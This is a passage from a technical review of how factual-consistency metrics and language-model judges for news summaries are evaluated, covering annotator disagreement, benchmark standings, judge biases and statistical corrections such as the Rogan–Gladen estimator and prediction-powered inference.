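Such additions were common in their 800 summaries by BART. Of 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details, 67.7% had support in the article, 15.5% were true additions, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm. The other 1.9% misused information from the article. Just over half of the added details were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of unsupported content was false, even for their best model. The two studies counted different units, but the contrast suggests that "unsupported" became a worse substitute for "false" as summarizers improved.

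Cao and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on these categories, with a kappa of 0.81. True additions are a problem when a benchmark has only two labels and must put them under one. Laban and colleagues count them as inconsistent, but if annotators accept them as harmless background, a metric that follows the definition strictly will appear to make mistakes.

### The ceiling on measured agreement

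Random mistakes in human labels limit the correlation that any metric can reach. In the standard model of measurement error, the maximum is the square root of the labels' reliability. If κ is the agreement between two annotators and each label combines the judgements of three, then roughly

maximum correlation = √(3κ / (1 + 2κ)).

For the XSum summaries in QAGS, a κ of 0.34 between annotators gives a maximum correlation of about 0.78 between a metric and the human judgements. This is only an estimate, because the formula treats kappa as a correlation and a majority vote as an average, but the best of the five metrics fell well short of it, at 0.44.

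Wrong human labels limit the balanced accuracy a metric can reach, and the limit depends on which labels are wrong. In 1,000 summaries with the proportions that Nahum and colleagues report for XSumFaith, 106 would be labelled "consistent" and 169 would have the wrong label. If mistakes are equally common under both labels, a perfect metric would score 83%. If the 169 mistakes include half of the "consistent" labels, it would score only 69%, because those 106 summaries determine half of the score. On XSumFaith, QAFactEval scored 63% and DAE scored 50%, both below the lower of these limits.

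Mistakes that people and metrics share raise the measured agreement. If annotators overlook a single false sentence, a metric that gives partial credit will match their labels better than a strict one. Incomplete labels can also make a metric look as good as a careful person. On the short stories, Subbiah and colleagues compared their own verdicts and those of a GPT-4-based checker with the freelancers' labels. Their verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, and the checker's had 67.1%. They then merged the errors that the different groups of people had found. Against the merged labels, their verdicts scored 85.8% and the checker's 65.3%. Part of their rise was automatic, because the merged labels included every error they had found.

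Random label errors affect system rankings less because they largely cancel out when there are many summaries per system. On XSum, GPT-3 is 40 points ahead of PEGASUS according to crowd workers' labels. The two could be equally consistent only if about 40% of the labels for one of them were wrong in the same direction. On CNN/DM, GPT-3 leads by two points, which is less than most label error rates researchers have found.

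## Claim-level checkers and language models as judges

Current language models agree with people fairly closely when they check news summaries one sentence at a time. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, GPT-5.5 matched human labels on 94% of sentences, but high agreement was easier to reach because most of the sentences were accurate. Whole summaries are harder to judge. On a standard set of CNN/DM summaries, the six published models that led a public leaderboard in November 2026 score no higher than QuestEval, a metric from 2021.

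### Three ways to check a summary

**Trained checkers** continue the entailment-based approach with better training data. AlignScore (2023) uses one network trained on seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrasing. It divides the article into passages of about 350 words or word pieces, scores each summary sentence against every passage, and averages the highest score for each sentence. A summary sentence that combines two article sentences can get a high score if both are in the same passage. SummaC prevents this because it compares each summary sentence with one article sentence at a time.

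MiniCheck (2024) addresses the same problem through its training examples. In one procedure, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support a fact only when read together, then a document that contains both. Removing either sentence gives a document that no longer supports the fact. The network must therefore learn to combine information across sentences, while FactCC learned only from altered versions of single sentences. MiniCheck's best version had 770 million parameters and performed about as well as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. FaithLens (2025) also explains its verdicts, and its training rewarded both correct answers and good explanations.

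In **claim splitting**, a language model breaks the summary into short statements of one fact each and rewrites them to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. A checker then decides whether the article supports each statement, and the summary's score is the share of statements supported. Suppose a summary says, "The mayor, a former nurse, resigned on Friday after an audit." This contains three claims: the mayor is a former nurse, she resigned on Friday, and she resigned after an audit. If the article says Thursday but supports the other two claims, the score is 2/3, and a reader can see that the day is wrong.

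Splitting a summary into claims seldom adds claims that the summary doesn't make. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three language models compared 1.1 million claims with the summaries they came from, and at least two of the three rejected only 0.22% of the claims. This test would not detect a lost connection between claims, so claim-level checkers can still miss discourse errors such as a wrong order of events.

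**Prompted judges** need no special training. A general language model receives the article, either the summary or a claim from it, and an instruction to decide whether the article supports that text. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) lists biases of general judges: sensitivity to the order of the texts, and a preference for long texts and for the judge's own writing.

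### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is the main public benchmark for such checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which every example has a source document, a claim and a human yes/no label. The overall score is the unweighted average of the 11 balanced accuracies, so WiCE, with 358 claims about Wikipedia citations, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that checking all of LLM-AggreFact could cost $100 with GPT-4 but as little as $1 with a small model on local hardware.

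In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the standings as of 15 November 2026. The best published average was 79.5%, for a decision model called nimble-v4-max, and the next four were between 78.5% and 79.0%. Their own system, GauntletScore, also reached 79.5%. It splits each claim into parts, asks up to three commercial models about them, and counts evidence against a claim only if two of the models agree. Its 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the top systems means little. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its individual verdicts, which anyone can compare with the public labels.

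Two of the 11 datasets consist of news summaries, 558 from CNN/DM and 558 from XSum. They come from AggreFact's newest group, so fine-tuned summarizers generated them, not prompted language models. Tang and colleagues had tested the older metrics on almost the same summaries with a single threshold, so the results can be roughly compared. MiniCheck's scores come from *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026).

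| Checker | Year | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 2021 | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| QAFactEval | 2021 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 2021 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 2026 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 2026 | 65.5 | 77.9 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 76.45 | 74.95 |

On XSum, the newer checkers are clearly better. On CNN/DM, only GauntletScore stands out, and its confidence interval is wide (69.8% to 83.0%) because only 57 of the 558 summaries are inconsistent. The comparison somewhat favours the older metrics, since Tang and colleagues used labelled summaries to choose those metrics' thresholds. Even so, it provides no evidence that the leading decision models have made progress on CNN/DM.

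The next table breaks down the averages. Readers A and B are two of the models inside GauntletScore, each judging the whole summary alone. Hobbs and Hinson do not name the two models.

| | CNN/DM, consistent accepted | CNN/DM, inconsistent caught | XSum, consistent accepted | XSum, inconsistent caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 97.4% | 36.8% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| Reader B | 98.2% | 33.3% | 84.9% | 62.3% |
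| GauntletScore | 95.0% | 57.9% | 64.9% | 85.0% |

On CNN/DM, Reader A misses nearly two-thirds of the inconsistent summaries. GauntletScore was right about 15 CNN/DM summaries that Reader A got wrong. AI agents judged that reading the summary one sentence at a time was the deciding step in eight of these cases, but no person checked this diagnosis. A typical inconsistent CNN/DM summary is mostly right and has one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped, so a model that judges the whole text at once tends to accept it. The third model in GauntletScore, a general-purpose one, scored 75.0% alone on a sample where the full system scored 77.1%, so a strong model can find many of these errors without the rest of the system.

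Rewording still causes errors. In all three rows, the acceptance rate for consistent summaries is 13 to 30 percentage points lower on XSum than on CNN/DM. Some of the difference may come from wrong labels, which are common in XSum data. But a checker that handles rewording poorly can still favour systems that copy from the article.

The benchmark covers news summaries by language models less well. The closest match is a set of summaries of broadcast interviews, on which the six leading published models score between 72% and 75%. They score 87% to 91% on RAGTruth, which includes news summaries by language models but mixes them with answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Scores on one kind of text are also a poor guide to scores on another. For example, nimble-v4-max scores 90.5% on RAGTruth, 67.6% on the CNN/DM summaries and 60.4% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions.

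### FaithBench and the hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested checkers on summaries that ten language models had written, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The source passages came from several datasets and were mostly a few hundred words long. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked suspicious passages in 660 summaries and gave each passage one of three labels:

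- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.
- **Benign:** the source does not support the passage, but common knowledge or logic does, and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

Each summary received the worst label given to any of its passages, or "consistent" if no passage was labelled. Agreement was fairly high when only "consistent" and "unwanted" were compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. It fell to 0.58 on a three-level scale that counted "benign" as consistent and placed "questionable" between consistent and unwanted.

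The automatic checkers did very badly. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 58%. GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1, a trained checker from Vectara, reached 56%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50% and 55%.

These figures are weak evidence of how checkers perform on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages with summaries on which five popular checkers had disagreed. If five checkers split three to two on a summary, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries cannot exceed 60%. MiniCheck and GPT-4-Turbo were not among the five, but the same summaries are probably difficult for them too. The scores are also out of date. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 71.9% for a small model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, under a prompting method called FaithJudge. It lists 75 source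 passages instead of 66, so it may have used a different version of the data.

A checker that fails on hard summaries can still rank systems well. Vectara's public leaderboard ranks language models by how often HHEM flags their summaries. Bao and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on the share of each model's summaries that their annotators labelled "unwanted". The two rankings agree on 40 of the 45 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.78). One likely reason is that the leaderboard includes the easy summaries that FaithBench leaves out.

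That result concerns ten models from 2024 and may not hold for newer ones. Hobbs and Hinson cite the leaderboard's figures for October 2026, when it gave the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Newer models may add more unsupported content, or they may write in a way that HHEM wrongly flags. There was the same doubt about GPT-3's low scores on CNN. Only human labels for the new summaries could show which explanation is true.

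### What 94% agreement means

The browser study provides such labels for current products, using 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced from 13,777 political news articles. GPT-5.5 rewrote each summary as sentences that could stand alone, then labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 2.5% were contradicted and 14.7% were unverifiable.

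People checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries to validate the labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 94% of the sentences and had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision (the share of sentences given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of sentences deserving the label that receive it). Two annotators had agreed with each other on only 87% of 269 sentences, with a kappa of 0.67.

The annotators found 163 unsupported sentences among the 880, so a program that always answered "supported" would have agreed with them on about 81%. The share of unsupported sentences that GPT-5.5 caught matters more. Its 94% agreement leaves about 53 disagreements. If half were missed errors and half were false alarms, GPT-5.5 would have caught about 84% of the unsupported sentences and accepted about 96% of the others, giving a balanced accuracy of about 90% and a kappa of about 0.80. The reported F1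 fits this estimate if it is an average over supported and unsupported sentences.

GPT-5.5's results are much better than the older metrics' results on news, but the tasks differ. GPT-5.5 judged single sentences, and nobody ran QAFactEval or SummaC on the same sentences. The figures also don't show that GPT-5.5 is more reliable than a person. After the two annotators settled their disagreements, one of them labelled the remaining 611 sentences alone, so the 94% mostly measures agreement with that annotator.

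Raw agreement can be even more misleading when errors are rarer. On LLM-AggreFact's CNN/DM summaries, Reader A and GauntletScore each match 509 of the 558 labels (91%), while always answering "supported" would match 501. But GauntletScore detects 33 of the 57 inconsistent summaries, and Reader A detects only 21.

The way sentence labels are combined can also reverse a ranking of systems. The browser study gives both the average share of supported sentences and the share of summaries with no unsupported sentence at all:

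| Browser | Supported sentences | Fully supported summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 12.1% |

On the same labels, Edge has the lowest error rate per sentence, but Comet has the largest share of summaries with no errors. Length could explain this, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent, the figures would correspond to about eleven sentences per summary for Edge and five for Comet. A developer's choice between them depends on whether a single error makes a whole summary inconsistent.

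### Strict and lenient judges

Yes/no judges differ in how much evidence they require, even though they have no visible threshold. *EJAI* (2026) shows this for an AI tool that presents arguments about the environmental effects of data centres. Four researchers, working in pairs, labelled 185 of its claims, and two language models judged the same claims.

| | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with people |
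|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |

The study treats a judge as reliable if it agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. GPT-4o passes this test and the much newer GPT-6 Astra does not. But a judge that never flagged a claim would have matched about 90.5% of the human labels and passed too. GPT-4o flagged fewer than half as many claims as people did, so its agreement with them is poor evidence that it finds errors. The researchers sensibly report the results of both judges.

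Newer judges are not always more accurate than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,625 human labels for claims from conversation summaries, and GPT-4o judged these claims with a balanced accuracy of 77.4%. Of six newer models, three did better, led by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 87.1%, and three did slightly worse, at 74.9% to 76.2%. The conversations included everyday chats, medical consultations and meetings, so the exact figures may not apply to news.

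Results still depend on the prompt, as they did when Tang and colleagues tried four prompts with ChatGPT. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) repeatedly adjusted the prompt for a DeepSeek model so that the model's judgements would match the researchers' own labels for 540 texts. On 108 new texts, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. A Kimi model with the same prompt stayed at 0.71. Testing only on the texts used for tuning would have greatly overestimated DeepSeek's agreement with the researchers' labels.

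A further problem arises when a judge scores its own summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had five models rate one another's summaries and those of human writers on a five-point scale. The main analysis leaves out each model's rating of its own work. Including these ratings narrows the human writers' lead in faithfulness over every model, and the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks from 0.49 to 0.26 points. Since a model's own rating is one of five in the average, Claude must have rated its own summaries more than one point higher than the other four judges did on average. For the other models, the difference was between about 0.3 and 1 point. A generally lenient judge would produce a similar gap, so self-preference may not account for all of it.

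FactCC and QAFactEval cannot be biased towards their own summaries because they do not generate any. Older and newer methods share other weaknesses. Filler phrases raised the scores given by SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts depended slightly on its prior knowledge.

### Checking against the article or against the world

Some claim-splitting methods look for evidence beyond the article. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* uses four of them (FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore) to compare human-written summaries with those of the five models. It counts a claim as supported if the source document or web pages support it. By this standard, the human summaries' scores average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1.

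Adding outside evidence turns a test of consistency into something closer to a test of truth. The two can differ in either direction:

| Content of the summary | Article only | World knowledge only |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact that the article omits | Unsupported | Supported |
| A mistake copied from the article | Supported | Unsupported |
| A correction of the article's mistake | Unsupported | Supported |

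With both kinds of evidence, as in this study, even the copied mistake may pass. The browser study contains a real example of the last row. An article gave the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official, as "He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not", which is the name of a chapter. The summary gave the book's real title, "On Call", so the annotator had to label the sentence "contradicted".

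True additions were more common. Of the 144 unverifiable sentences in the browser study's sample, 19 added accurate background, for instance that the Sensex and Nifty stock indexes are Indian. Another 19 used information from elsewhere on the web page, such as the title of an embedded video, which the browser could read but GPT-5.5 could not. Counting these 38 sentences and the corrected book title as acceptable would lower the share of faulty sentences from 18.5% to 14.1%. Only nine sentences were completely invented, but each was in a different summary, so they affected nine of the 90 summaries.

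A system's rank can depend on which kinds of content count as errors. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest error rate if only unwanted content counts. It drops to joint seventh if benign additions also count, because a benign addition is the worst problem in 21% of its summaries.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tests the effect directly by repeating its analysis without the web. The table shows the average score over the four methods when only the source document counts as evidence:

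| Dataset | Human summaries | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, several articles per summary | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Science papers, summarized for the public | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |

On the science papers, all five models beat the human writers when summaries are checked only against the source. The human writers often explain a finding with background that the paper does not contain, and this check penalizes them for it. When web evidence is included, the human summaries lead again. On the news dataset, human summaries lead under both rules, as they do on the other three datasets (Chinese novels, recorded talks and European laws). The science result should therefore not be assumed to hold for news without a test.

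The four methods provide only partly independent confirmation, because all of them used GPT-5.4 to split and check the claims, and any error it tends to make would affect all four. FaStFact also deliberately relies on the model's own knowledge, letting it label claims without looking for evidence when its confidence is above 0.995. However, the human ratings of faithfulness point in the same direction, which makes the lead more credible.

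This lead is compatible with the browser study's favourable results, because that study measured how many sentences were supported and had no human-written summaries for comparison. Language models could produce mostly accurate news summaries and still make more errors than careful writers.

Checking a claim against the world requires more decisions than checking it against an article. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that the score depends on which sources count as evidence and under what conditions a claim is judged, so their benchmark fixes the sources and a reference time. For news, the verdict can depend on when the claim is checked. Suppose an article reports 12 deaths after an earthquake, and the toll rises to 40 within a week. A summary that says 12 is consistent with the article and was correct on the day, but a checker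 that searches the web a week later could reject it.

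## Designing and testing metrics in light of the disagreement

A metric can rank two summarizers in the wrong order even if it catches the same share of errors in both, because it may reject more of one system's consistent summaries. Training metrics better and combining them reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Having people check a random sample of each system's summaries, and using the results to correct the metric, is more dependable.

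### Training a metric to ignore density

FactCC and DAE misranked most pairs of abstractive, faithful systems. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* tests a remedy called gradient reversal. An ELECTRA network converts the article and summary into a list of numbers. Two small classifiers use these numbers, one to predict whether the summary is consistent and the other to predict its density. The training examples are FactCC's altered sentences.

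Both classifiers learn in the usual way, by adjusting their weights to reduce their own errors. But the training program reverses the sign of the density classifier's signal before passing it back to ELECTRA, whose weights then change in the direction that makes density harder to predict. If C is the error in predicting consistency and D the error in predicting density, ELECTRA in effect minimizes

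C − λD.

The weight λ rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the network can start learning the main task before the density penalty takes full effect.

| Metric | Correlation with density | All pairs of systems ranked correctly | Abstractive, faithful pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC retrained on ELECTRA | not reported | 77.9% | 27.7% |
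| With gradient reversal | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The retrained FactCC is the fairest comparison for the new metric because the two differ only in the density classifier, which FactCC lacks. Adding that classifier more than doubled accuracy on the abstractive, faithful systems.

An accuracy of 59.2% still means about four wrong decisions in ten, which is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of only 0.18. The test covered 16 CNN/DM systems, none of them a prompted summarizer like GPT-3. The method also requires designers to name the misleading feature in advance, and the network may still rely on other misleading features, such as length. Ignoring density could have lowered accuracy, since copying does reduce errors, but accuracy over all pairs rose.

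### Combining metrics

Entailment-based and QA-based scorers make partly different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Fabbri and colleagues built QAFactEval-NLI from QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv. It sorts QAFactEval's scores for individual answers into bins, as SummaC-Conv does with entailment probabilities, and a small convolutional layer turns the number of scores in each bin into one QA score. A final layer combines this score with SummaC-Conv's using learned weights.

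The combination averaged 78.3% on the SummaC benchmark when trained on 50,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples, compared with 77.8% for QAFactEval alone. Training on human labels from each dataset's validation set raised the average to 79.5%. The combination scored 5.2 points higher than QAFactEval on FactCC's test data and 3.9 points higher on Polytope, but 2.2 points lower on XSumFaith.

Training on all the validation sets together did not help, probably because the best combination varies between datasets. A developer with a new kind of summary would therefore need new labels.

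*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses agreement between metrics to train summarizers. The summarizer writes two similarly worded summaries of the same text. SummaC-Conv scores both, and so does SBERTScore, which measures how close each summary is in meaning to the source. If the metrics rank the two summaries differently, the program discards the pair. Otherwise, training makes the higher-scoring summary more probable and the other less probable.

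When two metrics make independent mistakes, the choices they agree on can be more reliable than those of either metric alone. Suppose each metric picks the better summary in 75% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 62.5% of pairs, and their shared choice will be right in 90% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair but still be right in only 75%.

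In the experiments, the two metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs. Discarding these pairs improved the trained summarizer's AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five. On XSum, the full method raised AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 82.5 to 83.2 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

These gains are hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues measured them with other automatic metrics and a language-model judge, not with human labels. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore both give higher scores to summaries with filler phrases, so a summarizer trained with one could score higher on the other without becoming more accurate. General quality also fell. When GPT-4o-mini compared the new summaries with those of the models before this training, it chose the new ones less than half the time in seven of eight cases. It tended to choose summaries with more detail, and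 the training had taught the models to leave details out.

### Mean or minimum, and factuality apart from coverage

A metric that scores each sentence must combine those scores into one score for the summary. The mean estimates how much of the summary the article supports, while the minimum indicates whether the summary contains any error. In a longer summary, a false alarm is more likely to lower the minimum, and a single real error lowers the mean less.

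The choice between the minimum and the mean should therefore depend on the use. An editor who must not publish any false statement needs the minimum, along with a checker that raises few false alarms. The mean is suitable for comparing how much unsupported material different systems produce, provided that their summaries are of similar length.

Agreement with human labels is a poor way to choose between the two rules. Annotators sometimes accept a summary that is mostly right, so a metric can gain agreement by being lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the same pattern within sentences. On two datasets with human labels for each sentence, the mean of a language model's verdicts on the smaller claims in a sentence matched its label better than the minimum did, for every model tested. A manual check confirmed that some sentences labelled faithful contained unsupported claims.

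Coverage should be scored separately from factuality, since a summary has to leave things out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trains a model to represent texts by their facts and not their style, and to rate two texts as similar only if nearly all the facts match, which penalizes omission. After this training, the similarity between article and summary had a correlation of just 0.02 with SummEval's expert consistency ratings, compared with 0.21 before.

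*SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual collection of rated summaries, uses separate questions for attribution to the source and informativeness. One system did better than another on attribution (75% "yes" answers compared with 66%) but worse on informativeness (44% compared with 56%), a trade-off that a combined score would hide.

### How to test a metric

The test summaries should come from the systems that people currently want to compare. For each system, researchers should report the share of inconsistent summaries the metric catches and the share of consistent ones it wrongly flags, because an overall balanced accuracy can hide differences between systems in either share. Splitting each system's summaries by density would show whether false alarms increase as copying decreases.

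*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* recommends including simple baselines. If density ranks the systems as well as the metric does, the metric's ranking is not evidence that it checks facts. For labels on single summaries, a program that always outputs "consistent" is another useful baseline.

Edited summaries can test the metric more directly. Correcting an error should noticeably raise the score, while harmless rewording or an added filler phrase should not. People should check any rewordings that a language model writes. Ramprasad and Wallace also recommend testing with versions whose errors differ in severity, and with sources that contradict what a language-model judge has learned.

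Rankings of systems need confidence intervals. A common method is to draw articles at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the agreement between the metric and people, and do this many times. Deutsch and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation on SummEval, which ranges from no relation to a strong one. Scoring the entire test set with the metric, including summaries that nobody had judged, made such intervals narrower. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that collecting more human judgements also helped.

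Even a narrow confidence interval applies only to articles and systems like those in the test. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines the correlation it estimates this way. An interval from fine-tuned summarizers therefore gives little information about a metric's correlation with human judgements on prompted ones.

### Correcting a reversed ranking

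An invented case shows how false alarms can reverse a ranking. System A makes errors in 5% of its summaries and system B in 10%. The metric catches 70% of the inconsistent summaries from both, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's consistent summaries and only 3% of B's. For 1,000 summaries from each system, this gives:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries | 50 | 100 |
| Inconsistent summaries flagged | 35 | 70 |
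| Consistent summaries flagged | 95 | 27 |
| All summaries flagged | 130 (13.0%) | 97 (9.7%) |

A appears to be the worse system although it makes half as many errors. Scoring more summaries would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and came from medical screening. Let *e* be the true error rate, *p* the share of summaries flagged, *t* the share of inconsistent summaries flagged and *f* the share of consistent summaries flagged. Flags come from both kinds of summary, so

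p = t × e + f × (1 − e).

Solving for *e* gives the version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

e = (p − f) / (t − f).

For system A, this is (0.130 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05. For system B, it is (0.097 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 0.10. The correction recovers the true error rates and the correct ranking of the two systems.

People have to estimate *t* and *f* by checking some summaries by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works when the checked sample and the new summaries contain different shares of errors, provided that *t* and *f* stay the same. Estimates from one system can therefore be reused for another if *t* and *f* are the same for both.

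Reusing them would give badly wrong results in the invented case. With the average false-alarm rate of 6.5% for both systems, the formula gives 10.2% for A and 5.0% for B, almost exactly the reverse of the true rates. The gap between the two systems is also wider than in the raw flags.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. A language model judged answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

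The correction is fragile because it divides by *t* − *f*, which magnifies any mistake in *f*. This difference is 1 less than twice the balanced accuracy, so it is 0.6 for a metric with a balanced accuracy of 80% but only 0.2 at 60%, where dividing by it multiplies mistakes by five. Several of the older metrics were close to 60% on the newest CNN/DM summaries.

Small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, estimated one error rate from only three labels, and three of four corrected results were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover errors from a metric that never flags anything.

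### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating *t* and *f*. People check a random sample of the system's summaries, and the metric scores both this sample and a much larger set. The method can be written as

estimate = h + λ × (F − s).

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people found inconsistent, *s* is the share of the sample that the metric flagged, and *F* is the share it flagged in the large set. In the original method, λ is 1.

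Suppose people check 200 of system A's summaries and find errors in 12, or 6.0%. The metric flags 15.0% of this sample but 13.0% of the large set, so the sample probably contains slightly more errors than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6.0 + (13.0 − 15.0) = 4.0%. With λ = 0.25, it is 5.5%, and with λ = 0, it stays at 6.0% because the metric isn't used.

The original method can be less precise than using hand labels alone if the metric is poor. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing λ from the data, so that a less informative metric gets less weight. The next table gives each method's standard error in the invented case, in percentage points. It assumes 200 hand-checked summaries per system and a very large number of metric scores.

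| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| PPI++, best λ | 1.4 | 1.6 |

For system A, the metric produces nearly twice as many false alarms as there are errors, so giving it full weight makes the estimate worse. PPI++ improves the estimates for both systems, but only slightly for A. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two systems falls from about 5.1 points with hand labels alone to 4.1 with PPI++. The true difference is 5 points, so even 200 careful checks per system are barely enough to detect it.

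*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of hand labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between metric and labels. QAFactEval's correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 on XSum would save 8% to 19% of the labels, and its 0.61 to 0.68 on CNN/DM would save 37% to 46%. The real savings would probably be smaller, because they depend on the correlation within one system, and these correlations partly reflect differences between systems.

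Disagreement between annotators reduces the savings further. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tested a similar method on the language quality of CNN/DM summaries and on answers to questions, and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost. By their formula, a metric with a correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of labels needed if annotators never disagreed. If annotators' ratings of the same summary varied as much as quality varies between summaries, it would save about 25%. Asking annotators to edit a summary until it was acceptable, instead of rating it, cut the variance between them to about a third.

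Prediction-powered inference does not assume that the metric is accurate, but it does make other assumptions:

- **Random sampling.** The checked summaries must be a random sample of those the metric scores. Checking only suspicious ones would overstate the error rate.
- **Separate data.** Nobody may have used the checked summaries to train the metric or choose its threshold.
- **Correct labels.** If annotators overlook a third of the errors, the method estimates the lower rate that they would report.
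- **Enough errors.** The usual interval relies on a large sample. If only 1% of summaries are inconsistent, a sample of 200 will contain about two, which is too few.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the data into groups, choose a separate λ for each, and weight the results by group size. This makes the overall estimate more precise when a metric works better on some groups than others. Density would be a natural way to group summaries, since the metric could then count for more where text is copied, if it is more reliable there.

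### Which uses the evidence permits

**Finding summaries to check** is the safest use of a metric, because a person makes the final decision. In the invented case, an editor who read the 130 flagged summaries from system A would find 35 of its 50 errors after reading 13% of the output. The other 15 would remain among the 870 unflagged summaries, so the lack of a flag does not show that a summary is correct. Fabbri and colleagues give this warning about using metrics as filters.

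**Comparing similar systems** is reasonable if the metric flags the same share of summaries with errors (*t*) and the same share of summaries without errors (*f*) for both systems. The difference in the share of summaries flagged then equals the difference in error rates multiplied by *t* − *f*, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same, apart from chance. With *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, a five-point difference in error rates becomes a three-point difference in flag rates. With 500 summaries per system, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points, so even this comparison needs a larger test.

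Two versions of one summarizer with similar density and length are good candidates for comparison. Similar accuracy is not enough. FactCC and DAE ranked most pairs of the abstractive, faithful systems in the wrong order, although those systems had similar ratings.

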